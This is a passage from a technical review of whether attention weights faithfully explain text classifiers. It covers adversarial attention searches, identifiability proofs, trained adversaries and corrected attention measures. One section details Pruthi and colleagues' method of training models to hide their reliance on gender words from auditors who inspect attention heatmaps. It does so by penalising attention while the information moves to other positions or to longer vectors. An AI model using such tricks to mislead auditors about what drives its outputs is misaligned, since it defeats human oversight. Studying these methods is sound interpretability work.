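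The tolerance makes the search even easier when the model is confident. The film review scored 0.01, so any score up to 0.02 counts as unchanged, and the logit can be anything below about −3.9. The search could therefore put all the attention on a single strongly negative word. But for a text that scored 0.50, the logit must stay within 0.04 of its original value.

The same reasoning explains the diabetes result. Suppose, as an invented example, that one word in a record has a $u_t$ of 4, every other word has −2, and the logit is 3. The word must then hold five-sixths of the attention, because $4 \times \tfrac56 - 2 \times \tfrac16 = 3$. The search can rearrange only the remaining sixth, so the JSD cannot exceed 0.12. A prediction of no diabetes may depend on the absence of such a word, and then almost any selection of ordinary words will support it. The example shows that the search measures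 both how the model uses attention and how many other positions could support the prediction.

Recurrent encoders create more such positions because each vector contains information from its neighbours. We can write each vector as $h_t = m + d_t$, where $m$ is the mean vector over the text and $d_t$ is the difference from that mean at position $t$. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the weighted sum is $m + \sum_t \alpha_t d_t$, so $m$ reaches the output layer whatever the weights are. If most of the evidence is in $m$, shuffling the weights will have little effect on the prediction.

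Mohankumar and colleagues measured this overlap with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each encoder vector and the mean vector of the text. Conicity is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. Their LSTMs had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for randomly oriented vectors of the same size. The researchers then trained models to keep the vectors apart, either by adding conicity to the training loss or by removing from each new vector the component it shared with the earlier ones.

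The added loss lowered conicity by 71–93%, while accuracy changed by between −7.7% and +6.7% relative to the ordinary model. Shuffling the weights now changed the output substantially on datasets where it had little effect before. Attention to punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% of the total to 3.1%, plausibly because a full stop no longer carried a summary of the sentence before it.

This is good evidence that overlapping vectors weaken the effect of shuffling, because the experiment changed the overlap directly. But conicity does not fully determine the effect, because an output layer can be very sensitive to a small difference between similar vectors. On the diabetes records, the ordinary LSTM had a conicity of 0.61, in the upper part of the range, yet Jain and Wallace found that shuffling had a large effect for positive cases. The retrained model is also different from the original,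 so its more responsive attention cannot validate a heatmap from the original.

### When the attention output itself stays the same

The alternative weights discussed so far only had to preserve the final prediction. Brunner and colleagues proved that in a transformer, when the input is long enough, different weights can give exactly the same output even from an attention head. Everything the model computes afterwards is then identical too.

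Consider one query position, and let the row vector $a$ hold its weights on $n$ positions. Stack the value vectors, after the head's output projection, as the rows of a matrix $T$. The head contributes $aT$. If there is a non-zero vector $x$ with $xT = 0$, then

$$(a + x)T = aT + xT = aT.$$

The vectors $x$ with this property form the left null space of $T$. Its dimension is $n$ minus the rank of $T$, and the rank cannot exceed the length $d_v$ of a value vector. If the sequence is longer than $d_v$, some rows of $T$ must be linear combinations of others, so a non-zero $x$ exists. The weights are then not identifiable, meaning that nobody could work them out from the head's output, even knowing all the values.

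To be possible attention weights, the new weights must also sum to 1, so the entries of $x$ must sum to 0. Adding a column of ones to $T$ combines both conditions into $x[T, \mathbf{1}] = 0$ and removes at most one more dimension. In BERT, where $d_v$ is 64, an input of 128 tokens leaves at least $128 - 64 - 1 = 63$ independent directions for $x$.

The weights must not become negative either. A softmax over finite scores never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any direction keeps them all positive. The longest allowed step $\lambda$ along $x$ is the smallest value of $a_i / (-x_i)$ among the positions where $x_i$ is negative.

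Three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2 are enough for an example. The direction $x = (1, -2, 1)$ sums to zero and changes the output by $0 - 2 + 2 = 0$, so adding a multiple of it to the attention weights changes neither their total nor the output. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give an output of 1.0. Adding $0.2x$ to them gives 0.5, 0 and 0.5, while subtracting $0.3x$ instead gives 0, 1 and 0. These two new sets of weights have no attended token in common, so their JSD is at its maximum, but both still give an output of 1.0.

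Concentrated attention leaves much less room for alternative weights. If the weights on the same three tokens are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the output is 0.03. The only other weights that give 0.03 lie between 0.985, 0, 0.015 and 0.97, 0.03, 0. All of these put at least 97% of the attention on the first token, so their heatmaps would look almost the same. Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that there can be no alternatives at all when one position holds all the attention. The dimension of the null space therefore shows only that alternatives exist, and they could all produce nearly the same heatmap.

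The theorem does not explain all of Jain and Wallace's results. Their BiLSTMs had a hidden size of 128, so a 19-word sentence has far fewer positions than its vectors have dimensions. Unless those vectors happen to be linearly dependent, different weights always give different weighted sums. Adversarial weights can still exist for such a sentence because the output layer reduces the weighted sum to a single number, and two different sums can give the same prediction.

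### Which alternatives could a model produce?

All of these weights solve the equations, but a transformer's weights are constrained because it computes them from queries and keys. Suppose the key of each of the three tokens above is a single number, and the query is a number $q$.

If the keys are 0, 1 and 0, the weights are in the ratio $1 : e^q : 1$, and the output is 1.0 for every query $q$. Changing the query can move almost all the attention to or away from the middle token without affecting the output. With the same values but keys of 0, 1 and 2, the ratio is $1 : r : r^2$, where $r = e^q$. The output is then 1.0 only if $r = 1$, which makes the weights equal, so changing the query cannot produce other weights that give the same output.

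*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that the original proof omitted this restriction. Because a head's attention scores come from the product $QK^\top$, the rank of the score matrix cannot exceed $d_k$, the length of a key. Taking logarithms of alternative weights for all query positions recovers their scores, up to a constant for each row. If no choice of constants gives a score matrix of rank $d_k$ or less, no queries and keys of that length can produce the weights.

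They tried this on IMDB reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights that satisfied the conditions in Brunner's proof, then calculated the rank of the score matrix each would require. Every matrix had full rank, above the limit of 64, so the head could not have produced any of these alternatives.

This refutes the assumption that a head could produce any valid alternative, but the head might still be able to produce some. Random matrices nearly always have full rank, but a deliberate search might find alternatives of lower rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that attention is more identifiable than Brunner's result suggested. Even an alternative that satisfies the rank limit is not necessarily one the trained model can produce, because the model's parameters are fixed and it computes only one set of queries and keys for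 a given input.

Jain and Wallace concede that the attention module in their recurrent classifiers might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter later addressed this weakness by training a model to produce such weights itself.

### Attempts at a repair

One remedy is to change the architecture. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest shorter keys, which tighten the rank limit, or longer value vectors, which shrink the null space. To test longer value vectors, they gave each head vectors of 512 numbers instead of 64 and added the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. On IMDB reviews, the null space then stayed empty up to about 380 tokens. The theoretical limit of 512 was not reached, probably because words with related meanings have vectors that are close to combinations of one another.

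Neither change hurt accuracy. On IMDB, the ordinary design scored 0.803 with keys of length 64 and 0.884 with keys of length 1. The version with longer values scored 0.877 and 0.888. The pattern was similar on most of the ten datasets, but these were small models with one encoder layer, trained from scratch on classification. If a model does best when its keys are single numbers, the task probably doesn't need complex attention. The results are therefore weak evidence that a large language model could use the same design without losing accuracy. The design also doesn't help explain existing models.

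The other approach keeps the model and corrects the heatmap. Brunner and colleagues split each row of weights into a part inside the left null space of $T$ and a part perpendicular to it. Only the perpendicular part affects the output, and they call it effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, describe how to compute it. A singular value decomposition of the value matrix yields perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, \dots, u_k$ that span the null space, and effective attention is

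$$a^{\perp} = a - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \langle a, u_j \rangle\, u_j.$$

This takes a separate decomposition for each head, which makes the method slow.

In BERT, effective attention equals raw attention for inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two falls as inputs get longer. Brunner and colleagues found that a well-known peak of raw attention in the middle layers, on the separator token that marks the end of each sentence, almost completely disappeared in effective attention. So did a peak on punctuation in the last layers. The middle-layer heads had put much of their attention on separators, but that part of their attention did not affect their output.

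Sun and Marasović extended the comparison to five language tasks. They used an image classifier to sort attention maps by shape and found fewer with vertical stripes, the pattern typical of attention to separators. The share of maps with stripes fell from 35.5% to 13.6% on a sentence-similarity task, but only from 17.6% to 14.6% on sentiment classification. The classifier was trained on ordinary attention maps, so its labels may be less reliable for maps that contain negative numbers. Attention to BERT's classification token did not fall, although Brunner and colleagues had seen it fall in a single example. Sun and Marasović mention another method, which multiplies each weight by the length of its value vector. With that method, separators and punctuation also contributed little, but so did the classification token.

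Effective attention is awkward to use as an explanation because its weights need not sum to 1 and can be negative or larger than 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, therefore propose "efficient attention", which removes only the part of the weights that lies in the null space of $[T, \mathbf{1}]$. This guarantees that the remaining weights still sum to 1. They also claim to prove that none of these weights can be negative, which would make the result a distribution of attention.

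The sum is right, but the claim about negative weights is false. For the earlier values 0, 1 and 2, the null space of $[T, \mathbf{1}]$ consists of multiples of $(1, -2, 1)$. If the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, their dot product with this vector is $0.98 - 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.97$. The vector's squared length is 6, so the projection subtracts $0.97/6 \approx 0.162$ times the vector from the weights.

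| Weights | Token with value 0 | Token with value 1 | Token with value 2 | Sum | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw attention | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Effective attention | 0 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Efficient attention | 0.82 | 0.33 | −0.15 | 1 | 0.03 |

Naim and Asher's proof works by induction on the number of positions, and it is sound for two positions. To get from $n$ positions to $n+1$, they express the last weight in terms of the others and apply the result for $n$ to those that remain. But that result assumes weights that sum to 1, and the remaining weights generally do not. In the example, the first two sum to 1.15. This failure is likely to matter in practice because it can occur when attention is concentrated on one token, which is when a heatmap looks most informative. With more even weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the projection gives each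 token a valid weight of one third.

Efficient attention has one clear advantage over effective attention. Adding the same constant to every value changes neither efficient attention nor the differences between tokens, but it can change effective attention. For example, adding 1 to the values 0, 1 and 2 raises the first token's effective weight from 0 to 0.07.

Neither method recovers the weights that the model used. Each picks the vector with the smallest length among all those that give the same head output. These include vectors with negative entries and, for effective attention, vectors whose entries do not sum to 1. Choosing the smallest length favours an even spread. In the four-token classifier, efficient attention gives 0.39 to each of the two tokens that carry the same evidence, although their real weights were 0.7 and 0.1. The new values summarise the two tokens' combined contribution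 reasonably well, but they do not show which token the model attended to more.

Naim and Asher tested their method on four of Jain and Wallace's datasets, using recurrent models rather than transformers. Replacing raw weights with efficient ones should not change the predictions, but the root-mean-square difference was 0.02 to 0.03. They attribute this to calculation error, although it is much larger than ordinary rounding would produce. On AG News, it exceeded the 0.01 difference between predictions from the original and adversarial weights.

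Naim and Asher also argue that the original and adversarial weights have the same efficient attention, so the contradiction Jain and Wallace found disappears. That would follow if both sets of weights gave the same weighted sum, but the adversary only has to preserve the prediction. For short sentences, the projection may remove nothing, leaving the two sets as different as before. Naim and Asher call the differences between the projected weights negligible on one measure. On another, a weighted Euclidean distance, the projected weights differed by 0.15 on AG News and 0.33 on IMDB, while the predictions differed by 0.009 and 0.029.

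In a third experiment, they replaced each weight $a_t$ with $1 - a_t$ and found that the predictions changed. For a text of $n$ words, the new weights sum to $n - 1$ instead of 1, so without rescaling they make the weighted sum many times larger. A change in the prediction is then unsurprising, and we learn little about attention from it.

### Do trained models settle on arbitrary weights?

In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) found that separately trained models end up with related attention weights, at least on average, even if many sets of weights would serve equally well. They accept that attention is not identifiable "when treated as a free parameter". They compared 67 language models, from 0.27 to 117 billion parameters, by adding up the attention each token received from all heads and query positions. They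 multiplied each weight by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token, and removed the average effect of a token's position in the text.

Each model's ranking of the tokens in a document agreed closely with the consensus of the other models (mean rank correlation 0.87). The correlation with the consensus for a different document was 0.02, so the agreement came from the text and not from tendencies that all the models share. Rankings based on the attention weights alone gave similar results.

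Their explanation is that all these models learn to make similar predictions. They prove that two models with nearly the same next-token probabilities respond similarly to small changes in the input, if both models are smooth enough. The link to attention is empirical and not part of the theorem. In one small model, the average attention to a token had a mean rank correlation of 0.635 with the token's influence on the output, as measured by gradients. Token influence in Mamba and RWKV-4, two model families without attention, also agreed with the transformers' attention.

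Many weights would therefore give the same output if someone set them by hand, but training does not pick among them at random. Average attention reflects, to a fair degree, which tokens matter in a text. This gives some support to the claim that a highlighted word mattered, but less to the claim that the model produced its output because a particular head attended to that word. Maiorca and colleagues pooled hundreds of heads to get their result, and they note that individual heads in one model generally have no identifiable counterpart in another.

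## Is a distribution found by adversarial search a fair test?

The adversarial search finds new attention weights for one text at a time and passes them straight to the output layer, whether or not any model could have computed them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that this makes the search an unfair test of attention as explanation. They propose training a model to produce the alternative weights itself. This removes the problem but changes what the test measures, because the newly trained model is not the one that produced the original heatmap.

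### Objections to setting weights by hand

Wiegreffe and Pinter's basic objection is to detaching the attention weights from the parts of the model that compute them. In their view, people take the weights as an explanation because the model learned to attend to the words with high weights.

They also object that the search has too much freedom because it runs separately on each text. It can put all the attention on "was" in one review and on "by" in the next, with no rule connecting the two choices, whereas a real attention module must apply the same parameters to every review. Jain and Wallace therefore did not find a model that produces the adversarial weights they found for individual texts. They also did not measure how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so readers could not judge how unusual those weights were.

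A further objection is that a second explanation does not refute the first. This is right if the first explanation is a claim about where the output came from. In the four-token classifier, token 1 held 0.7 of the attention and supplied 2.8 of the logit of 3.0, and that remains true however many other sets of weights also give 3.0. But finding those weights does refute the claim that the output would have been different if the model had attended elsewhere.

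After the conference, Jain and Wallace revised their paper in response to a blog post by Wiegreffe and Pinter that raised an early version of these objections. In the revision, they conclude only that, since other heatmaps yield equivalent predictions, one cannot say the model made a prediction because it attended in a specific way. They accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but argue that the model should then highlight all of them. Ordinary training does not reward this, because any split of attention between two words with the same evidence produces the same loss.

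Wiegreffe and Pinter think whether an explanation must be unique depends on what the explanation is for. They see no reason for it to be the only one if it just has to be plausible. But for someone who wants to know how the model gets from inputs to outputs, they consider the demand for uniqueness well defined. They also value the counterfactual approach, but object to how Jain and Wallace carried it out.

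Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, raise a broader objection from the philosophy of science. They use James Woodward's account of causal explanation, which requires surgical interventions in which an experimenter changes one variable, holds the other relevant variables constant, and observes the outcome. They argue that edits to attention cannot meet this standard, because attention is part of a larger system and depends on everything the earlier layers compute. On their view, neither Jain and Wallace nor Serrano and Smith could establish a causal link, and attention weights alone can never provide a causal explanation. They recommend looking for non-causal explanations instead.

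An experimenter can edit the attention weights in the 2019 classifiers and learn how they affect the output, even though earlier layers normally set those weights. Jain and Wallace kept the encoder's vectors and the output layer fixed, so only the edited weights could change the output. But the weights sum to 1, so changing one means changing at least one other. An experiment can therefore isolate the effect of the whole set of weights, but not of a single weight. An edit can also put the model in a state it would never reach by itself, which is the problem Wiegreffe and Pinter set out to solve.

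### A model that learns to attend elsewhere

Wiegreffe and Pinter first train an ordinary BiLSTM classifier, the base model. They then train a second model with the same architecture, using the following loss for each text $i$, where $b$ marks the base model and $a$ the adversary:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(i)} = \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y_a^{(i)}, \hat y_b^{(i)}\big) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\alpha_a^{(i)} \,\|\, \alpha_b^{(i)}\big).$$

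The total variation distance (TVD) keeps the adversary's predictions close to the base model's, and the KL divergence pushes its attention away from the base model's. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The loss does not use the correct labels. The adversary is model-consistent because one set of parameters produces the attention weights for every text, including unseen test texts.

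For each dataset, the table gives the most accurate adversary whose attention had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of at least 0.4 from the base model's.

| Dataset | Base model's F1 | Adversary's F1 | $\lambda$ | Mean TVD | Mean JSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.0005 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.000525 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
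| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.0008 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

The adversaries classify about as well as the base models, although their attention differs from the base models' by 58% to 74% of the maximum JSD. Jain and Wallace's main finding therefore holds, but in a weaker form. In the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's search put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words a weight above 0.1.

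The new test is stricter than the old one, but it also changes the model. Jain and Wallace kept the model and gave it weights that it might be unable to compute, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter made sure that a model could compute the weights by training another model, with its own encoder. Suppose the base model attends to "waste" and the adversary attends to "was". The adversary's encoder may have learned to copy the evidence from "waste" into the vector at "was", so both heatmaps could correctly show where each model gets its evidence. The adversary proves that the architecture and the predictions do not determine the attention weights, but it does not prove that the base model's weights misrepresent that model.

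Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, repeated the training on seven classification datasets. Their adversary for AG News reached a JSD of 0.664 with a TVD of only 0.009, while the one for tweets about drug reactions reached a JSD of 0.194. They also report, without figures, that the method failed to produce different attention weights for question answering on the bAbI stories and inference between sentences on SNLI. Jain and Wallace's search had found alternatives for bAbI, so the restriction to a single set of parameters may matter more on these tasks. In question answering, attention has to fall on the position that answers the question, and a substitute position must support the same answer across stories. A different loss or a longer search might still find an adversary.

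### How much difference is unusual?

Two ordinary models may also attend differently if they are trained from different random seeds. To measure this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the base architecture from eight seeds and compared the attention weights. On SST, the weights changed surprisingly little. On Diabetes, they varied widely for texts without the diagnosis, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace's search found very different weights for those texts.

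Comparing models trained with different random seeds shows how much attention can vary when nobody is trying to change it. It does not show whether any model's heatmap is faithful, since two models can have different heatmaps that are both faithful, or similar heatmaps that are both misleading.

In the runs where $\lambda$ was zero, the second model only had to copy the base model's predictions. Its attention differed from the base model's by a mean JSD of just 0.04 to 0.10, so copying the predictions largely reproduced the attention too, unless the loss also rewarded different attention.

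Wiegreffe and Pinter also raised $\lambda$ step by step and plotted the mean TVD against the mean JSD. The curve stays low and rises steeply only near the end if attention is easy to manipulate, but rises early if even a small change in attention has a large effect on the predictions. Most of the curves stayed low until near the end, which Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge supports the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. On IMDb, the JSD rose from 0.043 to 0.615 while the TVD only doubled, from 0.011 to 0.022. On SST, they could increase the JSD almost arbitrarily with hardly any effect on the predictions. The clearest exception was the positive class of the Diabetes records, where Jain and Wallace had also found attention hard to replace.

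They nevertheless call the original result a considerable exaggeration, because the search for each text changed the predictions much less than trained adversaries did at a similar JSD. The comparison somewhat favours the search, which optimises the weights on the same text it is judged on, while a trained adversary has to generalise. Even the models that only copied predictions had a mean TVD of 0.008 to 0.032 on the test texts, so part of the gap comes from imperfect copying, not from attention.

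An adversary's position on the curve can also be quite unstable. On SST, increasing $\lambda$ by 1%, from 0.00052 to 0.000525, raised the JSD from 0.150 to 0.514, and a slightly larger $\lambda$ brought it back down to 0.420. The curve's overall shape is therefore more reliable than any single point on it.

### Do the weights help another network?

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether adversarial weights are as good as ordinary ones by using both to guide a simpler network, which processes each word separately and so cannot use context. They fixed the attention weights for each text during training and testing, and measured how well the network learned the task. They reasoned that if the adversary's weights were a true alternative to the base model's, the network should learn about equally well with either set.

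| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights the network learns itself | Weights from the base model | Weights from the adversary | Adversary's own F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.690 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.815 |
| IMDb | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.905 |

The base model's weights beat the weights the simple network learned itself on all four datasets, though only slightly on SST. The adversary's weights were much worse on three datasets. On SST they led to an F1 of 0.592, below the score of about 0.67 from labelling every sentence positive.

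For the guide test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used a stronger $\lambda$ of 0.001, which pushed the adversaries' attention further from the base model's than in the earlier table. On Diabetes this reduced the adversary's own F1 from 0.775 to 0.690, so some of the poor guidance may come from a poor model. That cannot explain the poor guidance on SST and IMDb, where the adversaries still classified well. Anemia is the exception, because the adversary's attention guided well there. Wiegreffe and Pinter point to the large share of positive texts, the few telltale words in them, and the adversary's smaller distance from the base model. But the JSD was 0.58 on Anemia and 0.62 on IMDb, a small difference to explain such different results.

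The guide test is good evidence that ordinary attention tends to fall on words that are informative by themselves, but it is much weaker evidence about faithfulness. If the adversary's encoder has moved the evidence from "waste" to "was", a high weight on "was" correctly shows where that evidence is. But the simple network receives only the word "was", which is uninformative by itself, so faithful weights fail the test. Weights written by hand from a dictionary of positive and negative words would probably pass, although they have no connection with the model they are supposed to explain.

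The weights can also encode the label. Suppose every text contains both "a" and "the", and a model that has read the whole text puts all the attention on "a" if the text is positive and on "the" if it is negative. The simple network would classify perfectly using those weights. Nothing suggests that the LSTM weights are this crude, but they come from a model that reads context, which could explain some of their advantage over weights that the simple network learns itself.

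Wen and colleagues tested more directly whether an adversary's attention weights reflect how the adversary itself produces its output. They estimated the mutual information between encoder vectors and the model's output, or how much the vectors reveal about the output, and compared the ranking by mutual information with the ranking by attention. The weighted rank correlation averaged 0.92 in ordinary BiLSTM models with additive attention and was only 0.02 to 0.09 lower in the adversaries. The estimate is rough because it groups vectors into clusters and pools them across texts by attention rank. Still, it suggests that adversaries attend to positions that are informative within their own encoders, even when the words at those positions look irrelevant.

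### Models that hide the words they use

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary has to avoid whatever the base model attended to. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) instead trained models to keep attention away from a chosen list of words while still using those words. They worried that a dishonest company could show attention weights to a regulator as proof that its model ignores gender.

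For each text, let $m_t$ be 1 if the word at position $t$ is on the forbidden list and 0 otherwise. The training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_t \alpha_t m_t\Big).$$

The sum is the total attention on forbidden words. The penalty is zero when these words receive no attention, about $0.69\lambda$ when they receive half, and grows without limit as their share approaches 1. For models with many heads, Pruthi and colleagues penalised either the average over heads or the head with the most attention on forbidden words, in case an auditor inspects the heads one by one.

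They chose tasks in which the forbidden words help. One was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies, after they had removed most female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender became a strong clue. Another was to identify a person's gender from a biography that contains gendered pronouns. In a third, they attached an unrelated Wikipedia sentence to each film review and treated every word of the review as forbidden. The results below are for $\lambda = 0.1$. Accuracies are percentages, and the BERT figures are for the head with the most attention on forbidden words.

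| Task and model | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention to forbidden words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3% | 96.4 | 0.08% |
| Gender, separate word vectors | 66.8 | 100 | 99.2% | 99.4 | 3.4% |
| Sentiment, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7% | 60.6 | 0.04% |
| Sentiment, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2% | 90.7 | below 0.01% |

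In most cases, attention to the forbidden words almost disappeared and accuracy barely changed. Accuracy was lower without these words, so the models must still have been using them. The sentiment BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy, perhaps because it was too small to meet both goals. In English-to-German translation, a mild penalty cut attention to the matching source words from 20.6% to 7.0% and lowered the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 23.7, compared with 14.9 for a model without attention.

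The models used the pronouns in more than one way despite giving them little attention. After training, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on pronouns to zero. The BiLSTM still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases, because its encoder had already passed the information to neighbouring positions. A model that attends directly to separate word vectors cannot pass information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns. A vector 100 times as long adds as much to the weighted sum with a weight of 0.008 as the original did with 0.8.

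These two workarounds mislead in different ways. In the BiLSTM, a low weight on the pronoun's position fairly describes how little the model takes from that position, but it is a mistake to read it as a weight on the word. In the model with separate word vectors, the weight misleads even about the position, because it leaves out the length of the vector. An auditor who only deleted attention weights would catch the long vectors but miss the information that had moved to other positions. Removing the pronouns from the text would reveal both.

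Pruthi and colleagues also tested the deception on three graduate students. Each saw 50 biographies per model, with words highlighted according to attention, and said whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students then rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighting captured the factors behind the model's predictions.

| Source of the highlighting | Predictions judged to depend on gender | Mean rating |
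| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary | 0% | 1.00 |
| Attention penalised on gender words | 0% | 2.67 |

All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The three students nearly always agreed with one another, but they are too few to show how regulators or the public would respond.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary was rated low because of its loss. Pruthi and colleagues found that it usually put all the attention on a single uninformative word, which looked absurd to the students. The KL divergence in the loss rewards this. Moving all the attention to a word with a base weight of 0.01 gives a KL divergence of 4.6, while moving it to a word with a base weight of one in a million gives 13.8. The JSD, which is the reported distance, rises only from about 0.67 to 0.69. Training therefore keeps pushing attention towards the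 words with the lowest base weights long after the JSD has almost stopped growing.

The penalty experiments show that a low attention weight cannot prove that a model ignores a word, at least when the auditor does not know how the developer trained the model. They do not show that ordinary models rely on words that get little attention, because Pruthi and colleagues had to add a penalty to get this behaviour. Without it, the BiLSTMs and the models with separate word vectors put 50% to 99% of their attention on the gender words, and BERT's heads put an average of 14% on them in the occupation task and 81% in the gender task. Pruthi and colleagues leave open whether attention gives real insight into an ordinary model, and argue that any insight depends on knowing what the training rewarded.

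### Making attention harder to replace

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, repeated the trained-adversary experiment but found it hard to draw conclusions from it. Because the adversary copies the base model's predictions, including its mistakes, they suspect that it also learns to rely on similar patterns and so ends up with similar attention. The small JSDs at $\lambda = 0$ are consistent with this. They also note that a high JSD does not show whether the alternative explanation is good, since moving attention from "waste" to "boring" can produce the same JSD as moving it from "waste" to "was".

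They therefore tried to change the classifier so that fewer alternative attention distributions would work. One method, which they call tying, penalises the distance between each encoder vector and the vector of the word at that position. Another trains the model to predict masked words as well as the label. Both encourage the encoder to keep each word's information at that word's position.

Tying made predictions depend much more on attention. On IMDb, shuffling the weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points in the ordinary model (from 88.3) and by 43.3 points in the tied model (from 87.1). On SST, the drops were 5.0 and 18.0 points. Tutek and Šnajder also calculated what each model would predict if a single position held all the attention. On AG News, the predicted class's probability averaged 0.887 across positions in the ordinary model and 0.615 in the tied one, so the ordinary model would make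 the same prediction from almost any position. The model trained on masked words was also harder to attack, because the same change in attention usually had a larger effect on its predictions.

Tutek and Šnajder count this fragility in attention's favour because it leaves fewer explanations that fit the same prediction. That is reasonable for the counterfactual claim, but fragility does not show that the highlighted word is the right one, and they accept that their methods are not foolproof. The effect may also depend on the number of layers. In a preliminary test with three LSTM layers, shuffling lowered F1 on IMDb by 1.4 points for the ordinary model and 21.3 for the tied model.

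### Can one score measure faithfulness?

Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned the trained adversary into a score called AtteFa, short for "attention faithfulness". They replaced the KL divergence with the JSD, which has an upper limit, and rescaled both terms to run from 0 to 1. This removes the need to choose $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{TVD}}{0.5} - \frac{\mathrm{JSD}}{0.693}, \qquad \mathrm{AtteFa} = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{TVD}/0.5}{\mathrm{JSD}/0.693},\, 1\right).$$

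Amini and Kosseim calculate the TVD from a single output probability, so it cannot exceed 0.5 here. A high score means the adversary could not change the attention without changing the predictions. On six familiar datasets, LSTM models scored between 0.01 and 0.12, and models that process each word separately scored between 0.19 and 0.44. Amini and Kosseim conclude that attention is less faithful when the encoder mixes words together.

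Other evidence supports the same conclusion, but the score has a serious flaw. An adversary that copies the base model perfectly, including its attention, has a loss of 0. One that ignores the text and always outputs a probability of 0.5 can have a lower loss. If the base model is confident, this adversary's average TVD is about 0.25, which rescales to 0.5. With maximally different attention, its loss is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$, so training favors it over the perfect copy. The resulting AtteFa is 0.5, a fairly high faithfulness score that is due entirely to the adversary ignoring the text.

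Amini and Kosseim built artificial texts of 50 to 100 words, in which a few words express a sentiment and every other word is "something". With 2, 5 or 10 sentiment words, the adversaries without context had a TVD of almost exactly 0.25, an AtteFa of about 0.5 and a mean F1 of 0.15 to 0.22, although the base models were nearly perfect. On IMDb, the F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.16. In these cases, training found no alternative attention that preserved the predictions, and the exact score depends on how the loss happened to balance its two terms.

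The LSTM adversaries preserved the predictions even on artificial texts with only one sentiment word. Their mean F1 was 0.947, their attention had the maximum possible JSD from the base model's, and AtteFa was 0.03. Since the rest of the text contains no evidence of sentiment, the retrained encoder must have moved that information to another position. The low AtteFa score therefore reflects how easily a new LSTM can move information, and it would be just as low if the original model had attended to the sentiment word and relied on it completely.

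## Is uniform attention a fair test?

Training an adversary takes a special loss function and many runs to find a good setting. Uniform attention is simpler because there is only one way to give every position the same weight. Researchers use it in two tests whose results are easy to confuse. They can train a new model with every weight fixed at $1/n$ (trained uniform attention) to test whether the task needs learned attention. They can also set the weights of an already trained model to $1/n$ (imposed uniform attention) to test whether that model depends on the weights it computes.

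### How the two tests can disagree

Suppose every text has ten words and is negative if it contains "dreadful" and positive otherwise. An ordinary model gives "dreadful" a value of −4 and every other word a value of 0, and its output layer adds 1 to the weighted sum. When "dreadful" appears, it receives 0.9 of the attention, so the logit is $0.9 \times (-4) + 1 = -2.6$ and the probability of "positive" is 0.07. Under imposed uniform attention, "dreadful" receives only 0.1. The logit becomes $0.1 \times (-4) + 1 = 0.6$ and the probability rises to 0.65, so the model classifies every negative text as positive.

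A second model, trained with uniform attention from the start, can learn a value of −36 for "dreadful". Its logit for a negative text is then $0.1 \times (-36) + 1 = -2.6$, the same as the ordinary model's. The task can therefore be solved without learned attention, even though the ordinary model fails when its learned attention is replaced with uniform attention.

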